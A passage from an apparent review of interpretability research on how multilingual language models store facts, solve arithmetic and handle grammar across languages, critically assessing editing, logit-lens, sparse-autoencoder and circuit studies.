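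An edit can also fail to transfer because the target language needs a different change. Verma and colleagues worked out which change a separate edit in the target language would have made, and found that much of it was perpendicular to the English change. They consider this the main reason for failed transfer. However, an English edit has to make the model produce an English word and a Hindi edit a Hindi word, so part of the difference may come from the wording of the answer rather than the fact.

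The same doubt applies to *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026), which edited 1,010 facts rooted in Chinese culture in newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. After 1,000 Chinese edits with MEMIT, Llama-3's answers matched the new facts 63% of the time in Chinese and 20% in English. Even the 20% is probably not transfer, because another editing method that seems to have had almost no effect on this model gave about the same English score whichever language it edited. Hu and colleagues also found that the Chinese and English edits changed the model's internal state in nearly perpendicular directions, and concluded that the model stores the two languages' knowledge in separate subspaces. Their evidence shows that the edits are separate, but not that the knowledge already in the model is.

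The results also depend on how the test is scored. Ifergan and colleagues required the exact false answer, while Verma and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer became more probable than the original one. By the looser standard, edits made in English to Llama-3.1-8B with a method called AlphaEdit succeeded for 97% of facts in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi and 58% in Chinese on one dataset. A model that passes this test might still give a third answer, but the figures suggest that an edit can have partial effects that exact matching misses.

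Successful transfer of an edit doesn't prove that two languages share a record either. "Paris" is spelled the same in English and French, so an edit could affect both languages just by making that string more likely. Ifergan and colleagues found that edits to birth and death years transferred well, while edits to the names of authors and film directors transferred poorly. One would expect this if identical spelling helps, since many languages write years with the same digits.

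Controlling the training data avoids the problems of editing. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every mention of certain facts' subjects from a model's Persian training text but left them in the English text. The wrong options in the test questions were chosen to prevent guessing by association. The model showed very little sign of knowing the facts in Persian. A strong presence in the English data was necessary for transfer but did not guarantee it.

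This is good evidence that learning a fact in English does not automatically make it available in Persian, but it does not show that the model would need to store the fact again for Persian. A model that has never seen a person's name in Persian may be unable to connect that name to what it learned in English.

### Facts the model has but fails to express

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, also studied Llama 2, along with a small version of BLOOM, and reached a very different conclusion. They tested 2,619 facts with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its middle layers to show which words rank highest at that point. From about layer 12 of 32, the correct answer rose towards the top of Llama 2's ranking, both in English and in the language of the prompt. After about layer 28, the English word fell in the ranking and the word in the prompt's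 language overtook it.

When Llama 2 answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, the correct answer usually still rose in the middle layers, but a wrong word overtook it in the last few layers. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model ranked "Ottawa" highly in its middle layers but answered 多伦多 (Toronto). Wang and colleagues conclude that the model finds the answer in a concept space that the languages share and makes the mistake when it switches to the output language. Lu and colleagues, discussed earlier, observed similar failures.

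To test this, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear map from a late layer (layer 30 in Llama 2, layer 21 in BLOOM) to the final layer, using questions the model already answered correctly. They then used the map in place of the last layers' computation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, which means the map removed only about one error in six or seven. The remaining errors may have other causes, or a linear map may be too simple to correct them.

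A model could share concepts across languages and still store facts separately for each one. It could look up Canada's capital in one place for English prompts and another for Chinese prompts, and both lookups could activate the same concept of Ottawa. The logit lens shows that the model has retrieved the answer, but not where it was stored. Conversely, Ifergan and colleagues' test could miss real sharing if the model makes a late error in switching to the output language. For example, an English edit might replace Ottawa with another city in a shared record, but the model might then fail to produce that city's Chinese name.

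Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, place the failure earlier. They gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step questions in eight languages. When asked in English for the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, the model went from Faris to the United States to Washington. When asked in Italian, it went through Canada and answered "Toronto".

The researchers traced the circuits with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component without running every patch. Many of the important neurons were the same across languages, and so were 70% of the ten most important attention heads in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Faris example, a head that picked up information about America in English picked up information about Canada in Italian. When the researchers amplified the America neurons and suppressed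 the Canada ones during the Italian run, the model answered "Washington". Sun and colleagues infer that the model stores facts in shared neurons, but that in some languages attention fails to route information to them.

The intervention shows that, given the Italian prompt, the model can use the same America neurons and get from the country to its capital. But those neurons represent a country, and the fact about Faris is a link between her and that country. The model might store that link separately for Italian or lack it altogether. The shared neurons are therefore better evidence for shared concepts than for a single record of each fact.

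Sun and colleagues then trained only the 40 most important heads, on 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy across the eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, with gains in all seven languages other than Japanese. This suggests that the training improved something the languages share. It is weaker evidence that these particular heads caused the errors, because training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead produced about two-thirds of the gain, raising accuracy to 17.6%.

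### Several neuron sets for one fact

A model may hold a fact in more than one place even within a single language. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, began with knowledge neurons, the MLP neurons that contribute most to a correct answer according to a gradient-based score. They then looked for what they call degenerate knowledge neurons. If N is the full set of knowledge neurons for a fact and P is the probability of the correct answer, a group D within N is degenerate when:

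P(N) − P(N without S) ≤ a low threshold, for every S that is only part of D

P(N) − P(N without D) > a high threshold

Switching off some of the neurons in the group does little harm, but switching off all of them does a lot. Chen and colleagues argue that the neurons are degenerate and not merely redundant because each may also help store other facts, so deleting one could damage those facts.

They found such groups in two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, and similar groups in BERT and GPT-2, which are monolingual. Storing a fact more than once therefore need not have anything to do with multilingualism, and the groups in m-BERT and m-GPT are not necessarily an English copy and a Chinese copy of each fact.

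However, the original evidence was weak. Chen and colleagues searched only for pairs of neurons because checking every possible group would have taken too long. A follow-up paper, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), tested this method on GPT-2 and found that switching off all the neurons the method identified reduced the probability of the correct answer by only 0.9% on average. With a new method, which groups any number of neurons by the strength of their connections, switching off some of the groups for a fact reduced the probability by 9.3% on average, and switching off all of them reduced it by 55.6%. This result fits the definition of degeneracy well, though the remaining probability suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

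The 2023 study also reports language-independent knowledge neurons, which contribute to the same fact in English and Chinese. They lie mostly in the last one or two layers, where Wang and colleagues found that processing becomes language-specific. This apparent contradiction may come from the studies' different models and methods, but it is a reason not to treat either location as a general rule.

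The parts of a model that support a fact can depend on the task as well as the language. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that the same fact depends on different parameters when the task changes, and calls the question of shared or language-specific storage "largely unanswered". Studies of language therefore need to keep the task and phrasing as similar as possible, because a difference in format could otherwise look like a difference between languages.

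Degeneracy is another reason an edit might not transfer between languages. If several groups of neurons can each supply a fact to both languages, an edit might override one group's answer for English prompts while Chinese prompts continue to use another group. A stronger test would switch off every group that supports the fact in English, leaving no working copy among them. If the model then failed to give the answer in Chinese too, but still answered unrelated Chinese questions correctly, the languages would share at least one part that both need for that fact. If it still gave the correct answer in Chinese, the researcher would have to show that the disabled neurons held the fact and were not just part of the English route to it.

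## Do models solve the same mathematics problem in the same way in every language?

One might expect a model to share more of its internal mechanisms across languages for mathematics than for facts. A model has to store a fact such as a person's birthplace, but it can work out the answer to a word problem it has never seen. If it learned the procedure once, it could use it in any language in which it understands the question.

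The usual test is MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), 250 English word problems professionally translated into ten other languages. The answers are numbers, so they can be compared directly across languages. But the translations contain errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which every second glass is cheaper in English but every additional glass is cheaper in German. A widely used scoring script also misread numbers in the French format, such as 2.000 for two thousand. With better translations and scoring, the gap between English and French for OpenAI's GPT-5 shrank from 17.6 percentage points to 1.2.

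### Swapping features between solutions

Bogdanov and Huang used MGSM to test whether a model that solves a problem in several languages uses the same internal features in each. They tested five open models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Each model wrote out its solution in the language of the question. When a model solved a problem in all six languages, they fed its solutions back through it and recorded the residual stream at the layers where representations of the different languages were most similar, as measured by CKA. These were mostly late layers, but in Phi-3-mini similarity peaked about a third of the way through the network.

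They trained a sparse autoencoder at each of the 78 layers and used it for the feature swaps described earlier, at positions up to 500 tokens before the end of each solution. They measured how much a swap changed the model's prediction of the token after the solution, using KL divergence, and divided this by the number of swapped features to get the disturbance per feature. A lower score means the features are more interchangeable.

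The second autoencoder that they trained at each layer, to make features more similar across languages, is the GI-SAE (geometry-invariant sparse autoencoder). Besides reconstructing the activations, it has to reduce a contrastive loss, which for one activation i is:

Lᵢ = −log( Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) )

The upper sum covers the other activations in the training batch from the same problem, and the lower sum covers all the other activations in the batch. The term s is the cosine similarity between two lists of feature values, divided by 0.1. The loss is small when an activation resembles others from its own problem much more than it resembles the rest. Dividing by 0.1 makes training concentrate on close matches, because a pair with a similarity of 0.9 adds about 55 times as much to a sum as a pair with a similarity of 0.5.

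The loss does not depend on which step of the solution an activation comes from, so it rewards similarity between the beginning and end of one English solution as much as similarity between the English and Chinese solutions. GI-SAE may therefore learn features that identify the problem rather than ones that carry out a particular step.

The table shows how many of the 128 active features two languages shared, as a range across layers, and how often GI-SAE lowered the disturbance per feature.

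| Model | Problems kept | Shared features, ordinary autoencoder | Shared features, GI-SAE | Layers where GI-SAE lowered the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |

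In both Qwen models, the languages generally shared more features in deeper layers. At the last layer tested in Qwen3-4B, GI-SAE cut the disturbance per feature from 0.0065 to 0.0011. In Gemma, CKA rose by 0.25 to 0.41, but the swaps became more disruptive. At layer 25, for example, a swap changed the most likely next token 18% of the time with the ordinary features and 52% with the new ones.

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that GI-SAE helps when a layer already shares a moderate number of features across languages. It lowered the disturbance at 20 of the 24 layers where languages shared 15% to 60% of their features, but at only one of the 17 where they shared more. However, their layer-by-layer results fit a simpler explanation, which is that GI-SAE works on Qwen models. It succeeded at all 25 Qwen layers, including four with less than 15% sharing and one with more than 60%. The four failures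 in the 15% to 60% range were all in Phi models.

Part of the Qwen result may come from GI-SAE reconstructing activations less well than the ordinary autoencoder. A swap doesn't change the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so a worse autoencoder changes less of it. At layers 16 and 19 of Qwen3-1.7B, GI-SAE's reconstruction error was three to four times that of the ordinary autoencoder, while the typical ratio was 1.5 to 2. The disturbance per feature fell by more than 90% at those two layers, but by only 37% and 48% at the two layers between them. This can't be the whole explanation, because GI-SAE also reconstructed Gemma's activations less well, and the disturbance grew in that model.

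### What the shared features carry

In the control swaps described earlier, at layer 29 of Qwen3-4B, values from the same problem in another language caused a disturbance of 0.0088 per feature, compared with 0.0114 for values from a different problem and 0.0127 for shuffled values. The shared features therefore carry something specific to the problem from one language to another, though most of the disturbance remains even when the problem is the same. At layer 21 of Gemma, values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive (0.0081) than values from the same one (0.0088), so Gemma's very high sharing of features is poor evidence that it shares mathematics across languages.

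Bogdanov and Huang also examined nine of the most consistently shared features, drawn from four models. Six respond to punctuation between the reasoning and the answer, one to the word that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German or "es" in Spanish, and two to the start of a step or a change of format. These features mark the structure of a solution and do not obviously calculate anything. However, the researchers considered only features active at the last token of the reasoning, which favours features that mark structure, so they may have missed shared features that do calculate.

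The main test has a similar bias. By the end of a written solution, the model has usually done the calculation and may already have stated the result in words. The next token is often formatting, such as the bracket that opens the answer block. A swap that leaves this prediction unchanged shows that the model still finishes its solution the same way, but not that it would still multiply the right numbers. A more direct test of the calculation would swap values just before the model writes an intermediate result and check whether it writes the same number.

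### Why the results do not rank the models

The models' ranking depends on the measure, which is one reason not to conclude that Gemma is more language-neutral than Llama. Gemma shares by far the most features. But with the ordinary autoencoder, each swapped feature causes a disturbance of 0.009 to 0.026 in Gemma, compared with 0.003 to 0.011 in Phi, so Phi's features are more interchangeable by that measure.

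Dividing by the number of features swapped does not fully correct for the larger swaps in Gemma. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the model's output scores. If the swapped features affect the output in unrelated ways, their squared effects add up and the total grows in proportion to the number of features, so division is fair. If the features all change the output in the same direction, swapping twice as many quadruples the total and doubles the KL divergence per feature, even though no single feature has become less interchangeable. A fairer comparison would swap the same number of features in every model.

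The models' results also cover different problems. Llama's cover the 60 problems it solved in all six languages, which are probably easier on average than the 202 for Qwen3-4B. Since the researchers set aside 15% of the problems for testing, Llama's test results come from about nine problems. Translation errors could exclude more problems, because a model that correctly solved a mistranslated question as written would not get the expected answer. Comparing the models only on problems that all five solved would be fairer, but it would leave at most 60.

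Each model also has its own autoencoder, and retraining an autoencoder can change its features considerably. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points and found that only 30% of the features recurred. The TopK type, which Bogdanov and Huang used, was particularly unstable. This may affect Bogdanov and Huang's conclusions less than it suggests, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that do recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. But a difference in feature counts between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how much retraining the autoencoder changes the count for a single model.

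Scaling is another difficulty. Bogdanov and Huang trained the autoencoders on standardized activations, subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its spread, but used raw activations for the main swaps. Raw activations would retain any large component that is the same on every input. That component could keep the same features active regardless of the problem or the language, which might explain some of Gemma's sharing. When they repeated the swaps with matching scaling, the comparison between the two autoencoders reversed at three of the six layers with usable results. The result held at both Qwen layers, and the one Gemma layer they tried produced no valid swaps.

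Comparisons between languages within one model are more reliable because both languages pass through the same weights and autoencoder. The study gives reasonable evidence that English and Chinese solutions in Qwen have some partly interchangeable features near the answer. It does not show that the rest of the solution uses the same mechanism, or that the models with fewer shared features use different mechanisms.

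### Locating the parameters for mathematics

Comparing weights directly avoids the autoencoder. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, a paper from the student workshop of the computational linguistics conference ACL, did this for English, German, French and Hindi in three models. They scored each weight W by its size and by the strength of the input it multiplies:

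score = Σ |W| × ‖X‖

Here ‖X‖ is the overall strength of that input across the tokens of one problem, and the sum runs over all the problems. For each language, they took the highest-scoring weights in each layer on GSM8K, the English collection from which MGSM comes, or on a machine translation of it. They then removed from this set the weights that also scored highly on general questions or reading comprehension. The remaining weights were the mathematics-related parameters for that language.

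The table gives the Jaccard overlap between these sets when Shomali and colleagues began with the top 10% of weights and used reading comprehension for the comparison.

| Languages | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and French | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| English and French | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| English and German | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| German and Hindi | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
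| French and Hindi | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| English and Hindi | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The overlap was highest in the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, the overlap between German and French was 0.19 in the first layer, 0.43 in the middle and 0.20 in the last. This fits the idea that the first and last layers deal more with the words of a particular language. It is hard to say whether 0.2 or 0.4 is low, though, without an upper baseline, such as the overlap between two samples of English problems.

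English had the largest set of parameters in all three models, which lowers its Jaccard scores with every other language. If an English set had 150 parameters and contained all 100 in a Hindi set, the score would be only 0.67. This difference in size may explain why Hindi overlaps more with German than with English. Shomali and colleagues also consider the possibility that the non-English languages share a subspace of their own. Alternatively, the German, French and Hindi problems may resemble one another because a single translation program produced all of them.

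To check that the parameters matter, the researchers set them to zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing each language's set, obtained from the top 0.1% of weights, reduced the number of correct mathematics answers by 82% in English, 67% in German, 60% in French and 76% in Hindi, while reading comprehension fell by 5% or less. But they zeroed each set only when testing the model in that set's language. Zeroing the English set and testing the model in German would show whether its mathematics in German depends on those parameters too.

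The parameters affect more than mathematics. Removing about 16,000 of them from Qwen3 4B raised its English score by 19%, mainly because the model then followed the required answer format more closely. The score rose by only 5% under a scoring method that accepted any format.

The models' performance varied across the four languages, so most of these differences are not examples of degeneracy. Llama 3.1 8B solved 77% of the problems in English and 42% in Hindi. Scores were closest in German and French, at 59% and 58%, and these two languages also had the highest overlap. Some of the variation in overlap may therefore reflect how well the model works in each language.

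### Low overlap and a shared calculation

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, looked at this connection between overlap and success. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós". The median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

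Each format's circuit was defined as the 1% of MLP neurons with the most influence, as measured by attribution patching. The average Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random selections would score about 0.005, so these overlaps are well above chance, but the mechanisms still look mostly separate.

The results for individual problems suggest otherwise. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the influence of the neurons in the digit circuit. The model almost always got the answer wrong when the total was low, and was much more likely to be right, though far from certain, when it was high. They then patched these neurons, and the problems on which this had the most effect were again usually the ones the model solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format,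 and much stronger than for random neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the proportion of correct answers held equal, a circuit from any of the four formats helped to predict success in each of the others.

The average overlap is therefore low partly because the models often fail. They got most of the Italian problems wrong, so the average Italian circuit mainly describes how they produce wrong answers. When they succeed, they seem to rely more on neurons they also use for digits. This is evidence for a shared arithmetic mechanism that the models use less reliably in some languages than in others. It doesn't show that they follow the same steps in every language, because de Varda and colleagues identified which neurons matter but not what those neurons compute.

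*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) carried out the kind of intervention that Shomali and colleagues' work lacks, but it compared symbols, word problems and computer code instead of languages. It identified the late MLP neurons that were important in all three formats. Keeping only those neurons active in the late MLP blocks preserved nearly all of the arithmetic performance, and disabling them quickly destroyed it. Attention and the earlier layers remained intact, so the result applies only to the last part of the computation.

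### Moving mathematical features into another language

Larger models may also work through a problem in a similar way in different languages. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on MGSM in 11 languages. It used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank from layer to layer. Within each model, the rank improved in much the same way in every language, even though accuracy differed.

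That pattern is weak evidence for a common mechanism, because different computations could produce the same average curve. Some of the answers may also come from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model could solve without writing any reasoning and changed one number in each. The models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time when they had to answer immediately.

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tested whether strengthening features from a model's solutions in one language would improve its accuracy in a weaker one. For example, they took problems that Gemma-2-9B solved in English but not in Korean, and looked for features that were prominent in the English solutions but never in the failed Korean ones. Of the 28 features they selected for this pair, 25 were active in both languages,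 often more weakly in Korean. They then strengthened the selected features while the model worked in the weaker language. On 311 problems from MATH500, a harder benchmark, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 52.4% in Korean, from 48.2% to 51.8% in Vietnamese and from 48.2% to 49.2% in Thai.

These gains amount to between 3 and 11 problems, and Song and colleagues chose the features using results from the same benchmark. Strengthening random features lowered accuracy in Korean and Thai, but in Vietnamese it raised accuracy to 52.3%, slightly more than the selected features did. The best evidence comes from suppressing the features during English problems. Suppressing the features selected for Korean lowered English accuracy from 56.9% to 50.2%, while suppressing random features lowered it to 55.1%. English solutions therefore seem to depend on some features that can also help in Korean. In the Thai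 comparison, English accuracy was 54.0% with the selected features suppressed and 55.2% with random features suppressed, a difference of about four problems.

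## Is grammar handled by one mechanism or by several?

Grammar allows cleaner experiments than arithmetic does. Changing "man" to "men" changes which verb form is correct and little else, so researchers can run two nearly identical sentences through a model and trace the difference. Because languages have different rules, researchers can also predict where two languages should share a mechanism and where one should need an additional one. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on English and Chinese.

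### A circuit for choosing a name

The first task was indirect object identification, which works almost the same way in both languages. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already worked out how GPT-2 small, an English model from 2019, does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other in 99.3% of such sentences.

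A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that perform most of this computation. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") read this record and send a signal that steers later heads away from both occurrences of "John". Those later heads, called name movers, raise the probability of whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

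Even within English, this circuit performs some of its tasks in more than one way. A second group of heads, the induction heads, also detects the repeated name, but it uses information about "John" that other heads have copied to the word after it. Backup name movers normally contribute little but take over when researchers disable the regular ones. Two negative name movers attend to the correct name, as the regular ones do, but lower its probability. Wang and colleagues suggest that they may make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss when those predictions are wrong.

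### The same circuit in English and Chinese

Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to translate the sentence templates and names into Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations. They then tested the multilingual model BLOOM-560M and two models each trained mainly on one language.

| Model | Language | Prefers the correct name to the other name | Correct name is the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
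| BLOOM-560M | English | 100% | 96% |
| BLOOM-560M | Chinese | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-2 small | English | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| CPM-distilled | Chinese | 84.5% | 57.5% |

The researchers ran BLOOM on 50 sentences in each language and counted how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream. The counts for English and Chinese had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, they compared the English counts with those from an unrelated English task about verb tense, and the correlation was 0.48. Some heads evidently contribute heavily whatever the task. But changing the task lowered the correlation more than changing the language did, so which heads BLOOM used depended more on the task than on the language.

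The researchers also checked what the heads do, using path patching and then Wang and colleagues' tests for each type of head. Path patching is a version of activation patching that replaces a head's value only along chosen connections, such as its direct route to the output. Most of the important heads did the same job in both languages, so the overlap is unlikely to come from shared heads with different functions.

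This is strong evidence of overlapping circuits, but it does not test causal transfer, because each patch stayed within one language. The circuit also leaves out part of the computation. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 could not do the task when they disabled all its MLP blocks after the first layer, and the attention heads alone do not show whether those blocks work the same way in English and Chinese.

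### Two models trained separately

GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled have the same architecture and number of parameters, but they learned from different texts in different languages. Both still developed duplicate-token heads, induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, connected in much the same way. This is the study's best evidence that models converge on one mechanism. Because the two models share no weights, the similarity seems to come from the task itself, perhaps together with the architecture.

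The two circuits differ in one part. GPT-2 has negative name movers, while CPM has what Zhang and colleagues call a copy-suppression head. This head takes its input directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the probability of the repeated name, "John".

The different labels exaggerate the contrast. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of GPT-2's two negative name movers on ordinary text and found that it mainly performs copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's probability. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it raises the probability of "war". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

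The remaining difference is what triggers the heads, which determines the name they suppress. GPT-2's negative heads suppress the name that the name movers predict, which here is "Mary", the right answer. CPM's head responds to the repetition and suppresses "John", the wrong answer. Disabling the S-inhibition heads should therefore affect the two models differently. GPT-2's name movers might start to predict "John", and its negative heads would then suppress "John" instead of "Mary". CPM's head should suppress "John" in either case.

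This is the clearest small example of degeneracy between languages, because two networks of the same design do the same task in mostly the same steps, with one part wired differently. The example is imperfect because the models did not perform equally well. GPT-2 ranked the correct name above the incorrect one 99.5% of the time and CPM only 84.5%, and the gap was much wider in how often the correct name was the top answer. Language may also not be the cause of the difference, since there was only one model for each language, and CPM-distilled is a compressed version of a larger model, while GPT-2 small is not.

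### An extra step for English

In the study's second task, the model has to put English verbs in the past tense, so "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" should continue with "walked". Chinese verbs don't change form for tense, so the model only has to repeat the verb in the matching Chinese prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested 62 regular English verbs and their translations on Qwen2-0.5B, a small model that is stronger in Chinese than BLOOM.

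Three late attention heads, which copy the verb, mattered in both languages. Without them, the correct English verb fell by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking of possible next words, and Chinese verbs fell by 202. Two other heads, which promote past-tense words, mattered mainly in English. Disabling them raised the English present-tense forms by 83 places and the correct Chinese verb by about five.

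The late MLP blocks showed the sharpest contrast between English and Chinese. In English, disabling them reduced how often the model ranked "walked" above "walk" from 97.44% to 47.44%, roughly what guessing would give. Chinese has no second verb form to compare, so the researchers could only count how often the correct verb was the top answer. That share fell from about 25% to 24% in Chinese, a difference of one verb, and from 58% to 18% in English. The Chinese result depends on only about 15 correct answers, but the model should have lost most of them if the blocks had been as important as they were in English.

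The two languages therefore share the copying step, and English adds a step that changes the verb's form. This is not degeneracy, because the extra components perform a function that the Chinese task does not require. A component can also represent something in both languages but matter in only one. For example, the words that the tense heads promote include Chinese verbs followed by 了, which marks a completed action, even though the Chinese task did not need these heads.

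### Agreement between subject and verb

Most research on grammar across languages concerns agreement, the rule that gives "the man is" but "the men are". Early work looked for the individual neurons responsible. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. For a sentence such as "The doctor near the cars observes it", they calculated:

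y = p(wrong verb form) / p(right verb form)

They then gave one neuron the value it would have had if the sentence had begun with "The doctors", left the other neurons alone, and calculated y again. The neuron's effect is:

effect = y after / y before − 1

If the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the effect is 2. A neuron that carries no information about number has an effect of about zero.

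In every model and language, the effects followed one pattern across the layers when the subject and verb were next to each other and another when words came between them. Mueller and colleagues also report two distinct sets of neurons for the two cases, though some neurons contributed to both. They leave open whether the model has two separate agreement mechanisms or a single one whose result it uses differently depending on the sentence. A model may therefore use more than one mechanism for the same rule within a single language, and researchers comparing English with French could mistake a difference in sentence structure for a difference between the languages.

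How many neurons the languages shared depended on the type of model. In XGLM, which predicts the next word as most current models do, the 30 most influential neurons overlapped between languages more than chance would predict, although most of them were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, which fills in missing words, languages rarely shared neurons. All the languages except Finnish are closely related, which should have made sharing easier to find.

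Mueller and colleagues also studied monolingual models. The layers that mattered most for agreement varied by language in these models but were similar across languages in the multilingual ones. The variation among monolingual models is compatible with the close match between GPT-2 and CPM, because two models can carry out the same steps at different depths. Trott's work on previous-token heads showed that depth varies even among English models.

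Low overlap between sets of neurons is also weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because a model can spread a variable such as grammatical number over many neurons. Later studies have looked for directions and features instead of individual neurons.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found such a direction in Google's Gemma 2B. Using activation patching, they identified a single attention head in layer 13 that brings information about the subject to the end of the sentence. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's output on English sentences. This direction separated singular subjects from plural ones. A neuron in the next MLP block reads the signal. Its positive activations promote plural verb forms such as "are" and "were", while its negative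 activations promote singular forms such as "is" and "has". The neuron does the same for the Spanish verbs in the study.

To test whether Spanish uses the same signal, they changed the head's output while the model processed Spanish sentences:

new output = old output ± α × (English number direction)

The number α, chosen on a separate set of examples, sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. Apart from the verbs, the model's most likely next words stayed mostly the same, so the change did not simply disrupt the output.

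This is a causal transfer test, and it avoids one weakness of distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until it produces the desired answer. Principal component analysis finds directions by variation alone, so the direction was not chosen for its effect on the verb. The same kind of head appeared in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the verb choice for plural Spanish subjects but only weakened it for singular ones.

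English and Spanish share the number signal and some of the neurons that use it, but other neurons between that signal and the output are specialised by language. For example, one neuron in layer 17 responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and other languages, but not in English. The evidence covers only one family of models and two European languages that both mark number on the verb.

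### Grammatical features in many languages

In a broader study, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found shared features for several grammatical concepts. They tested two models with eight billion parameters, Aya-23 and Llama 3, on 23 languages. Aya-23 was designed for those languages, while over 90% of Llama 3's training text was English. For each language, the researchers trained probes to detect concepts such as number, gender and tense in the activations of a middle layer. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

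The Jaccard overlap of these features between languages was as high as 0.5. For two languages, that score would mean that about 21 of the 32 features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models for most concepts, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require a balanced mixture of languages in training.

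Some of the overlap is not specific to one concept. The features for "singular" and "masculine" overlapped by about 41%, probably because many languages mark both with a single ending or pronoun. Training the autoencoders mostly on English text may also have inflated the measured sharing between languages, because they may have missed features that only other languages use. The researchers did check that the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from other languages well.

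When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average performance of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%. These results show what the probes rely on, but the model may rely on something else when it generates text.

They therefore also altered features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a single feature often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and rarely affected other grammatical concepts. This did not work for every concept, and the researchers had to adjust the strength of the change for particular concepts and languages, often to values far above any that occur naturally. Some attempts produced nonsense, and some features with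 a large effect on a probe had little effect on the text. The study gives good evidence that languages share grammatical features that can control a model's output, but it is less clear how much the model normally depends on them.

### A test in fifteen languages

The most thorough causal test so far is the August 2026 study by Boguraev and colleagues, who used distributed alignment search on four models with one to three and a half billion parameters. Two of the models, mGPT and Tiny Aya, are explicitly multilingual, and the other two are small versions of Llama 3.2. The study covers 15 languages, including Russian, Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, though not every language has every construction. Seven European languages appear in all three parts:

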